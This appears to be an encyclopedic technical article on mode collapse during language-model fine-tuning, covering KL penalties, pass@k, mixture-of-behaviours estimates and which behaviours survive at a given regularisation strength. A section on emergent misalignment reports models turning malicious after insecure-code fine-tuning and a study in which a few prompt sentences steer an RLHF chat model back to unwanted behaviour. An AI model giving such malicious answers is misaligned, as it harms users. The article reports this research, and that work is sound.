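# Mode collapse and the survival of minority behaviours when a language model is fine-tuned toward a reward

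## Language models, rewards and what mode collapse means

Mode collapse happens when a generative model concentrates its probability on one or a few kinds of output, at the expense of others it used to produce. Researchers used the term before today's language models existed, to describe image generators that settled on a handful of pictures. In language models, mode collapse appears after fine-tuning. For example, a model that could write free verse and haiku before fine-tuning might afterwards answer nearly every request for a poem with rhyming couplets.

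A language model defines a probability distribution over outputs, given a prompt. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and the software draws one, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model solves a quadratic equation by factorising in 90% of its answers and by completing the square in the other 10%. Each method is a behaviour, meaning a recognisable kind of output, and the percentages are the behaviours' shares, written w. Completing the square, with w = 0.10, is a minority behaviour. It is worth keeping, unlike some minority behaviours, such as a habit of flattering the user.

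During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This sets the original share of each behaviour, and fine-tuning then changes those shares. The base model is the model as it was before the fine-tuning in question.

### Four ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers to prompts, written by people or other models. It raises the probability of those answers by minimising the average of −log p(answer | prompt). Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes SFT as the stage that teaches format and basic instruction-following. The mix of examples matters because the loss does nothing to preserve a method, such as completing the square, that none of them uses.

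Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from scores instead of model answers. Developers start from a model that can already follow instructions. They collect human judgements about which of several answers is better, and fit a reward model, a second network that turns any answer into a number. Then the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the high scorers. The usual objective is to maximise

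average reward − β · KL(model, reference model)

where the reference model is normally the base model, KL measures how far the trained model has moved from it, and β, the regularisation strength, sets the price of moving.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves. Write p for the trained model, p₀ for the reference model, y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one. The loss on a pair is

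−log σ( β · [ log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] )

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when training raises the preferred answer, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the rejected one. Only the gap counts, so both probabilities can fall while the loss improves. (Some developers add an SFT term on the preferred answer for this reason.) With perfect optimisation and matching preferences, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF.

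Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same training loop as RLHF but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number is correct or the code passes its tests. An answer earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results. Two correct methods earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour factorising over completing the square, or prevent either method from disappearing during training.

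### KL divergence and what the penalty is for

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one distribution, P, to another, Q, is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y)/Q(y) )

The KL divergence KL(P, Q) is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is an average over samples from P, so the order of P and Q matters. With a fixed target, forward KL is KL(target, model) and reverse KL is KL(model, target).

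The quadratic equation shows how much the order can matter. Take the base model's 90/10 split as the target, and let training shrink the minority method. In natural logarithms:

| Minority share after training | Forward: KL(base, trained) | Reverse: KL(trained, base) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| 0.0001 | 0.596 | 0.105 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.105 |

Forward KL grows without limit as the minority method disappears, but reverse KL levels off because it is an average over the trained model's own samples, and a method the model never uses contributes nothing to that average. Deleting a behaviour with share w and scaling up everything else in proportion gives a reverse KL of only −log(1 − w).

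The RLHF objective uses the reverse KL divergence as its penalty, which penalises new behaviour much more heavily than lost behaviour. Raising a method's probability from 0.0001 to 0.10 adds 0.596 to the divergence, while removing a method that had a probability of 0.10 adds only 0.105. The objective then multiplies the divergence by β. Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives 0.05 as the fixed β in open-instruct, a public training codebase. At that setting, the penalty for removing the method is about 0.005 units of reward, which a slightly higher average reward would outweigh.

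Developers wanted the penalty because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and optimising hard against it produces text that scores well but reads badly. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language and mathematical reasoning that readers can follow but that ends in a wildly wrong answer. The penalty keeps the model close to text that the base model would be likely to produce. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds that it can reduce forgetting and overconfidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) also supports the penalty as a way to preserve variety. It presents the penalty as the obvious answer to "distribution collapse", since it makes closeness to the pretrained distribution part of the reward.

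Many current recipes omit the KL penalty. The first RLHF work on language models adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL. Later work used a small fixed β, and much of RLVR uses none. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty to speed up learning, and Kimi K3's developers use neither a penalty nor a reference model. When Lambert and colleagues trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0.

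If a flexible model still has one peak after full optimisation, the likelier explanation is that its target had one peak, rather than the popular explanation, which is the direction of the KL. SFT minimises a forward KL to its training data, which textbooks call "mass covering". RL with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL, which they call "mode seeking", to the base model reweighted toward high reward. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse in RLVR to this mode-seeking direction. But Lambert points out that RL is equivalent to minimising a reverse KL only when the objective includes the penalty, and many RLVR runs omit it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) also shows that the textbook contrast applies to restrictive models, such as a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks. A flexible model can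 match both peaks, so minimising either KL gives the same distribution.

### On-policy data and repeated attempts

On-policy data are training outputs sampled from the current model. RLHF and RLVR use them, at least approximately, while SFT normally uses a fixed set of examples from elsewhere and DPO a fixed set of pairs. On-policy training can directly reward a minority behaviour only when the model produces it, and a method that appears once in ten thousand answers will be missing from most batches.

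Evaluators often look for rare successes with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single answer to a given question is correct with probability s, and the samples are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

A model with s = 0.01 has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%. The benchmark figure is the average over questions.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at large k. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared a small reasoning model with a version of it after long RLVR training. On a leg-counting task, the trained version succeeded on 28% of questions with one attempt, against 4% for the base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model reached 40% and the trained version only 30%. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, out of ten questions, the base model answers four correctly one time in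 ten and never answers the other six correctly. Its pass@1 is 4% and its pass@1,024 is almost exactly 40%. If the trained model answers three of the ten correctly nearly every time and the others never, its pass@k stays near 30% however many samples are drawn.

On a hard graph-colouring task, however, Wu and colleagues found no loss by this measure. Pass@1 rose from 12% before training to 96% after, and both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. These results don't show whether the trained model still had as many ways of colouring a graph, because one reliable method is enough for a perfect pass@k.

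### Three losses that share a name

People use "mode collapse" or "loss of diversity" to mean at least three different things: fewer kinds of answer to one prompt, lower entropy, and lost skills on other prompts. Strictly speaking, only the first is mode collapse, and the other two can occur without it.

Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. People often compute it token by token, where low entropy means the model is confident in its token choices. If the model in the quadratic equation example splits 90/10 between its two methods and has 100 equally likely wordings for each, the entropy over whole answers is 4.93. Deleting the minority method and spreading the surviving one over 1,000 wordings raises entropy to 6.91, even though one kind of answer is gone. Keeping the 90/10 split but cutting each method to ten wordings lowers entropy to 2.63 with both methods intact.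 Something like the first case occurs in real models. Wu and colleagues found that some RLVR models had higher average token entropy than their base models, while their final answers had become more concentrated.

A developer may also want lower entropy. A model that is 80% confident that the answer is "yes" could say "yes" in four samples out of five and "no" otherwise, or it could say "probably" every time. The second policy has lower entropy and serves most users better.

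Losing skill on prompts outside the training set is usually called catastrophic forgetting. Lambert recounts an experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained models to navigate city streets using absolute directions such as north and east, then tested them with left and right. Per-step accuracy on that test was 80.8% before training. SFT lowered it to 1.3%, while RL raised it to 91.8%. Sampling repeatedly from the training prompts would not have revealed the drop. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, treat forgetting and falling pass@k as separate effects of RLVR that often occur together. Either can occur alone, so testing for one does not reliably detect the other.

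### How the term entered discussion of language models

Much of the early discussion confused these meanings. It began with *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. janus compared davinci, an early GPT-3 model from OpenAI, with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same noncommittal answer every time, often assigning more than 99% probability to a token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

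janus also tested the obvious deflationary explanation, that tuning had merely lowered the effective temperature (the setting that controls how sharply sampling favours likely tokens). Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little. At 1.9 the text soon fell apart into word salad, and until it did, it kept to the same stock answer. When janus rewrote part of an answer by hand, the continuation usually drifted back to the stock ending.

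The post's original title blamed RLHF. That was wrong, at least about this model, and janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also distinguishes it from its successor, text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. A commenter reported asking OpenAI's Jan Leike where the top-rated outputs came from, and Leike answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether some of those models had been through RLHF. If they had, supervised fine-tuning may have copied a collapse that RLHF had caused.

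In 2023 a second post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, argued the opposite. It defined collapse as a large rise in confidence and a fall in entropy, and compared the models on a few random-number prompts. The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, and the models showed no consistent ordering. The post suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF, which ordinary SFT lacks, might hold entropy near the base model's. The evidence was thin, since there were few prompts and the comparison at first used the wrong base model. One commenter also objected to using entropy as the measure, because an OpenAI model trained to write positive text had ended its stories in wedding parties whatever the prompt, and the route to each wedding could vary enough to keep token entropy high.

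The authors later added a note conceding that OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was an example of lower entropy after RLHF. The report measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and found that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but significantly less so after post-training. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the SFT before it. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) did separate them, in other models, and found that instruction tuning worsened calibration while RLHF afterwards had little further effect. A model's confidence in the letter A, B, C or D also doesn't show how many kinds of essay it can write.

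The dispute over whether RLHF or SFT causes the loss of diversity is now mostly of historical interest, because it probably has no general answer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of the open model Olmo 3 and found that the sharpest loss came at different stages depending on the training data. A more useful question for someone about to start a run is which behaviours will remain, given a base model, a reward and a β. With a KL penalty, the ideal outcome has an exact formula, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that it depends mainly on β and on how differences in reward compare with differences in base probability. To use the formula, one has to estimate what the base model does now, and how often.

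## Describing a model as a mixture and estimating each behaviour's share

One can write the base model's distribution over outputs as a weighted sum:

p₀(y) = w₁·p₁(y) + w₂·p₂(y) + … + w_K·p_K(y)

Each component pᵢ is the distribution of outputs within one behaviour, and the shares wᵢ add up to 1. For the quadratic equation, p₁ covers the model's possible wordings of a factorising solution, with w₁ = 0.90, and p₂ covers those of a solution that completes the square, with w₂ = 0.10. The network generates an answer one token at a time, but the probabilities of the finished answers are the same as if it drew a behaviour first and then a wording.

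### Where the components come from

The simplest way to define the components is with a rule that puts each output in exactly one category, such as "contains Python code" or "opposes the proposal". A behaviour's share is the total probability of the outputs in its category, and its component is the base model's distribution restricted to that category and rescaled to sum to 1. This decomposition is exact for any model and any such rule, because it only regroups the outputs. It usually suits solution formats and stated opinions.

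The shares of data sources and personas are harder to estimate because their outputs overlap. A forum troll and a polite expert can both write "thanks for the question". *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model of text from many sources is still a mixture. If each source i supplied a fraction wᵢ of the training text and has its own distribution pᵢ, the probability of a passage whose source is unknown is Σ wᵢpᵢ. A model that has learned this distribution has the same decomposition, even if nobody labelled the sources.

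One can then merge sources. If three sources have shares of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the last two are abusive, they combine into an abusive component with w = 0.10. Wolf and colleagues reduce a model to two components this way, one better behaved than the model as a whole and one worse.

The weak step is the assumption that the model has learned the distribution of its training text. Pretraining pushes the model toward that distribution by minimising the forward KL from the text to the model. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, treated the components as implicit authors and tested how closely real models match human writing. They had seven open models continue human conversations, before and after instruction tuning. The pretrained versions gave the real human replies about the same probability per token as their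 own samples, as a good model of human text should. The instruction-tuned versions gave their own samples much higher probability than the human replies. A mixture of human authors therefore describes a freshly pretrained model better than it describes the instruction-tuned model from which RLHF usually starts.

### How a prompt changes the shares

Suppose the wᵢ are the shares before the model has seen any prompt. Given a prompt x, Bayes' rule turns them into

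wᵢ(x) = wᵢ·pᵢ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼ·pⱼ(x)

where pᵢ(x) is the probability that component i would produce the text of the prompt. Components that make the prompt likely gain share.

With two components, odds are easier to work with. The prompt multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two components. Suppose an abusive component has w = 0.01, and the prompt is a sentence 50 times more likely in abusive text than in other text. The odds go from 1:99 to 50:99, so the abusive component's share rises to 34%. A second sentence with the same ratio raises it to 96%.

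Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, a model that had been through RLHF. They had no way to extract a true component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the unwanted behaviour and sampled prompts from the copy. About three sentences were enough to turn the chat model toward that behaviour, close to what they calculated from the fitted mixture. (The same mechanism underlies their theorem that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring back any unwanted behaviour whose share is above zero.)

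The shares that matter for planning a training run are those on the full training prompts, including the system prompt and chat template. A behaviour with a 1% share on bare questions might have a 30% share, or almost none, once the template is added.

### Estimating a share by sampling

The basic method is to draw N outputs to the same prompt, sort them into behaviours and count. If n of them show a given behaviour, the estimate of its share w is n/N, with a standard error of √(w(1 − w)/N). For w = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.003, so the estimate will usually land between 0.4% and 1.6%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of this share, or 0.001, takes about 9,900 outputs. The sampling settings should match those of the training run, since a low temperature or a cutoff that drops unlikely tokens can shrink a minority behaviour's share before training starts.

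The easiest way to sort outputs by behaviour is by their format markers. A short script can check for a code block, a tag or a characteristic opening phrase. The *Echo Chamber* study tracked solution formats this way. The script will miss a behaviour that appears without its usual marker.

Opinions, personas and methods of proof normally need a classifier, often another language model with a written rubric. Its errors matter most for small shares. If the classifier catches a fraction t of true cases and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the measured share is

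m = w·t + (1 − w)·f

If a behaviour's true share is w = 0.01, and a classifier has a true positive rate of t = 0.90 and a false positive rate of f = 0.02, the measured share m is 2.9%, nearly three times the true share. Measuring t and f on hand-labelled outputs allows the estimate to be corrected with w = (m − f)/(t − f). The correction is unreliable when w is much smaller than f, because even a small error in f can then be larger than w.

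Clustering helps when nobody knows the categories in advance. A text encoder turns each output into a vector, an algorithm such as k-means groups nearby vectors, and the fraction of outputs in each group is an estimated share. Kang and colleagues used MAUVE, a score that clusters human and model replies together and compares the two sets of fractions. If a group contains many human replies and few model replies, the model underproduces that kind of reply. The encoder and the number of groups determine what counts as a behaviour, and the groups may reflect topic or length instead of the difference of interest, so someone has to read samples from each group.

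All of these methods need the behaviour to appear at least once. As in the pass@k formula, the chance that N independent samples all miss it is

(1 − w)^N

| Share w | None in 8 samples | None in 64 | None in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 94% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 90% |

The column for 8 also matters in training, because many RL recipes draw a small group of answers to each prompt and compare them with one another. A behaviour with a 1% share is absent from 92% of groups of 8, and training cannot reward it in those groups.

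The formula also gives an upper limit on a behaviour's share when the count is zero. Setting (1 − w)^N to 0.05 gives w ≈ 3/N, so if the behaviour never appears in 300 samples, its share is below about 1% with 95% confidence, though not necessarily zero.

### Behaviours too rare to sample

Counting stops being useful once w is well below 1/N. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, the count is then almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. That paper estimates a slightly different quantity, the probability that a randomly drawn prompt makes a particular token the model's top choice. One remedy is importance sampling, which draws prompts that make the event more likely, then weights the results to correct for this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead searches the model's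 internal activations, concentrating its samples step by step on the rare event.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk from a smaller test. They estimate the probability that each query produces the behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they had tested. The method suits a developer worried about the worst prompt among millions, but it doesn't estimate the behaviour's share of responses to an ordinary prompt.

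The probability the model gives to prewritten texts is a signal that takes less compute to measure. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) pairs a harmful and a harmless answer to the same question and tracks the difference in their log-probabilities. This difference can change even when no sampled answer is harmful. It doesn't estimate the behaviour's share, w, because w is the total probability of every text that shows the behaviour, and the prewritten answer is only one of them.

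### Does fine-tuning change only the shares?

The decomposition always exists in some form, but it predicts the result of training only if fine-tuning mainly changes the shares rather than the components. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a similar account, in which pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas and fine-tuning acts like Bayes' rule, with the training examples as evidence. Personas gain share if they would have given the training answer and lose it otherwise. The proposal also allows for new, or at least changed, components. They note that no persona from pretraining knows Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, so the model has to learn it afterwards.

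Most of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code and the models gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This fits the persona account, in which a malicious programmer is more likely than a competent assistant to write such code, so training on it raises the share of malicious personas, which also affect answers to other questions.

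Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a persona inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They trained it on the model's activity on pretraining text. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment in another model, o3-mini. Because a reward carries far less information than example answers, Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had. After the insecure-code training, about 200 benign examples were enough to remove the misalignment. This suggests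 that fine-tuning hadn't destroyed the well-behaved persona, though it doesn't show that the model's other personas survived intact.

Nadaf ran a more direct test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical text under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences defined a persona subspace of a few directions among thousands. Harmful fine-tuning normally left 27.7% of judged answers misaligned. Projecting the subspace out of the activations throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Injecting the persona subspace into the model without any fine-tuning raised misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4%.

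These results are strong evidence that the structure existed before the harmful training, and weaker evidence that the training only amplified it. The projection also removed the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. Removing the subspace after training reduced the misalignment by only about a third. In Nadaf's own insecure-code runs, code framed as educational caused at least as much misalignment as code without that framing, though the persona account predicts it should cause less. All of these results come from one model that had already been instruction-tuned, so they can't show that the subspace dates from pretraining.

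Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that the components themselves degrade. They had models from four families answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different personas, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora. If fine-tuning had only changed which persona answers by default, a model told to play the tour guide should still answer much as before. Instead, after insecure-code training, the share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the rating scale rose from 19% to 73%. Across the four families, the consistency of repeated answers fell by 75% on average. The models still did about as well on a general knowledge test, so they hadn't just become incapable. In one model, Qwen3-235B, the internal representations of different personas also varied along fewer dimensions, most clearly in the final layers.

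Costa and Vicente partly answer the objection that reweighting alone could explain their results, with a malicious persona grown so large that it affects the model's answers despite the role-play prompt. When they told the original models to play toxic characters, the ratings for care and fairness dropped, whereas in most of the misaligned models those ratings stayed high. They accept that reweighting and degradation can happen together. Their control is a bigger problem for mixture calculations. Harmless training on secure code lowered consistency by 60%, so much of the damage to the components seems to come with fine-tuning in general.

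*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) proposes an explanation of emergent misalignment that doesn't involve a persona switch. It measures how far each test prompt lies from the training prompts in the base model's activations, and finds that this distance predicts how harmful the answers become after fine-tuning. This is evidence against a persona whose share rises equally on every prompt, but weaker evidence against a mixture whose shares depend on the prompt, since nearby prompts might well have similar shares.

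The cleanest test is in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small models on text from five artificial sources in equal proportions. They then put more and more examples from one source in each model's prompt and inferred the shares from how quickly its predictions improved. The inferred shares were noisy but roughly equal. Light supervised fine-tuning on one source strongly changed the shares but left the model's knowledge of each source mostly intact, while longer training damaged its knowledge of the other sources. DPO did more harm, lowering accuracy even on the source it was meant to favour. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that models are Bayesian, because other curves fitted the data about as well. Still, reweighting looks like a reasonable first approximation for light fine-tuning, though a less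 reliable one for longer training or DPO.

### Limits of the decomposition

Different mixtures of personas can produce the same distribution of outputs. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. It could be an equal mixture of one persona that always answers "yes" and another that always answers "no", or of one that answers "yes" 80% of the time and another that does so 20% of the time. No amount of sampling on this prompt can distinguish the two mixtures, but training can affect them differently. If training gives the whole share to the first persona, the model ends up answering "yes" every time in the first case and 80% of the time in the second.

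Categories defined by a sorting rule avoid this problem, since their shares can be found by counting. But many rules are possible, and sorting by method gives different components from sorting by tone. A rule is useful for predicting the effect of a reward if it separates outputs with different rewards.

The components also share one set of parameters, so training on one can change another that never appears in the training data. Nadaf found that fine-tuning on bad financial advice raised the log-probability margin for harmful answers to medical questions by 51, and that fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the margin on financial questions by 11. A calculation that treats the components as separate models would miss these effects.

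Finally, an average share can hide large differences between prompts. Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48. A behaviour with an average share of 1% might appear in 1% of answers to every prompt, or in every answer to 1% of prompts. One sample per prompt can't distinguish the two cases. In groups of 8 answers to the same prompt, the behaviour appears in about 8% of groups in the first case, nearly always alongside other behaviours, and in 1% of groups in the second, where it makes up every answer. It is therefore better to draw repeated samples on each of many prompts and keep the shares separate than to pool them into one number.

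## Calculating which behaviours survive at a given regularisation strength

When training has no KL penalty and one output earns more reward than every other, the best possible model produces that output every time, because moving probability to it from any other output raises the average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley start from this fact in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they share all the probability, and the objective doesn't determine how they divide it. Neither better exploration nor a better reward would prevent this collapse. Even a reward model that judged poems perfectly would favour a model that wrote the same poem every time.

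With a KL penalty, the optimum is a whole distribution, and one can calculate it from the base model, the reward and β.

### The tilted distribution

Write r(y) for the reward of output y, p₀ for the base model and p for the trained model, all for a single prompt. The objective is

Σ p(y)·r(y) − β · Σ p(y)·log( p(y)/p₀(y) )

Since r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

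−β · Σ p(y)·log( p(y) / [p₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] )

The terms in square brackets don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ p₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), gives the tilted distribution:

p*(y) = p₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

β·log Z − β·KL(p, p*)

Only the KL term depends on p, and it is zero only when p = p*, so p* is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026) derives the result in much the same way in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* and traces its history. Physicists call p* a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists published versions of the result in 2005 and 2007, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence.

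By the same expression, the objective at p falls short of its optimum by β·KL(p, p*). Because this is another reverse KL, deleting a minority behaviour from p* lowers the objective very little.

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

p*(y₁)/p*(y₂) = p₀(y₁)/p₀(y₂) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

GX-Chen and colleagues base most of their analysis on this ratio. Adding 5 to every reward leaves it unchanged, while multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. A β copied from another project is therefore of little use unless the rewards have the same scale. Rescaling rewards separately for each prompt also makes the effective β vary between prompts.

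Bai and colleagues found that during RLHF training, average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. Korbak and colleagues mention this finding, but their account doesn't explain it. The tilted distribution has the same property if the base model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Tilting then raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ·√(2·KL). This match suggests that the formula may describe real runs, but a run in progress needn't pass through tilted distributions on its way to the optimum.

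### From single outputs to whole behaviours

Adding up p* over the outputs of one behaviour gives that behaviour's new share. If the base model is the mixture Σ wᵢpᵢ, then

new wᵢ = wᵢ·Mᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ·Mⱼ, where Mᵢ = Σ pᵢ(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Mᵢ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the component's own outputs. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) derives the same rule for robot training data pooled from several sources, where a source gains weight if its samples score well.

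A behaviour's effective reward is β·log Mᵢ, so the average reward alone is not enough to predict the behaviour's new share. The effective reward is close to the average at large β and approaches the reward of the behaviour's best outputs as β shrinks. Suppose the majority behaviour has a 90% share and always earns 0.7, while the minority behaviour earns 0.5 in 99% of its outputs and 1.0 in the remaining 1%, for an average of 0.505.

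| β | Minority's new share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.6% |
| 0.05 | 31% |
| 0.02 | 99.97% |

The minority behaviour first loses share because most of its outputs are worse, then takes over because a few of them are the best available. At β = 0.05, outputs that originally made up 1% of the minority behaviour make up more than 99% of it. A count of behaviours would show the minority doing well, but not that it has lost most of its original variety.

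If rewards within a behaviour follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its effective reward is μ + σ²/(2β). At β = 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.1 adds as much as raising the average reward by 0.1, so a more variable behaviour can beat a more consistent one that has a higher average. Real rewards usually have a maximum, so the formula eventually fails as β shrinks. *On efficiency gains via augmenting a tiny sample with a massive auxiliary* (2026), a statistics paper, derives the same factor for a tilted mixture of two bell curves. In its example, a tilt equivalent to β = 0.5 would push one component's weight below 0.03%, which it calls "exponential component starvation".

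To estimate each behaviour's share after fine-tuning a real model, one can sample outputs from the base model, score them and sort them into behaviours. Each output gets the weight exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and a behaviour's predicted share is its fraction of the total weight. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward first avoids numerical overflow without changing the shares. This method needs no training run, and the same samples can be reused for many values of β.

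The estimate becomes unreliable at small β, when a few outputs have nearly all the weight. In the example above, the minority's best outputs are 0.1% of the base model's outputs, so 1,000 samples miss them 37% of the time. At β = 0.05, an estimate without them would put the minority's new share at 0.2% instead of 31%. A useful check is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 10,000 samples have an effective size of 5, the predicted shares depend on about five outputs. This check can't detect a high-scoring output that never appeared in the sample.

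### A 90/10 model at different values of β

The effect of β is easiest to see when all outputs showing the same behaviour earn the same reward. The minority-to-majority odds start at 1:9, and training multiplies them by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the minority's reward minus the majority's. The table gives the minority's share at the optimum.

| β | Minority earns 0.1 less | Equal rewards | Minority earns 0.1 more |
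|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 10% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 10% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.0005% | 10% | 99.96% |

At β = 0.01, the lower-scoring minority accounts for about 5 outputs in a million, too few to matter for most purposes. GX-Chen and colleagues use a more extreme case, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used setting. The factor is then exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³.

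If the minority earns 0.1 more reward, it overtakes the majority once β falls below 0.1/ln 9, or about 0.046. More generally, two behaviours have equal shares when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in the logarithms of their base shares. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the version for single outputs in a small simulation with 100 possible outputs. Of the two favoured outputs, the first had a reward of 0.75 and a base log-probability of −4.05, and the second had 1.0 and −5.95. By the formula, the second should overtake the first once β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the first was still ahead at β = 0.15, and the second was ahead at β = 0.10.

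A developer who wants to keep a lower-scoring minority can also solve for β. To leave it with a share of at least w_min, β must be at least

|Δ| / log( [w/(1 − w)] / [w_min/(1 − w_min)] )

A minority behaviour that starts with a 10% share, and whose reward is 0.1 lower than the majority's, keeps at least half its share only if β is at least 0.134. At β = 0.05, the setting in the open-instruct codebase, it keeps half its share only if the reward gap is below about 0.037. Reward models have errors, and an error of that size in favour of the majority could halve the share of a behaviour that people like just as much.

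### Rewards that only pass or fail

With a pass/fail reward, lowering β doesn't have this extreme effect. Let s be a behaviour's pass rate, the fraction of its outputs that earn 1 while the rest earn 0. Its average of exp(reward/β) is

M = 1 − s + s·exp(1/β)

As β approaches 0, the last term outgrows the others, so the ratio of two behaviours' M values approaches the ratio of their pass rates. In the limit, the new shares are proportional to w·s.

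Suppose the majority passes 40% of the time and the 10% minority passes 80% of the time. Passing majority outputs are then 36% of the base model's outputs, and passing minority outputs are 8%. As β falls, the minority's share at the optimum approaches 8/44, or 18%. Doubling a behaviour's pass rate relative to its rival can at most double its odds. The minority's share is 13.5% at β = 1 and 18.2% at β = 0.1, so reducing β further has almost no effect.

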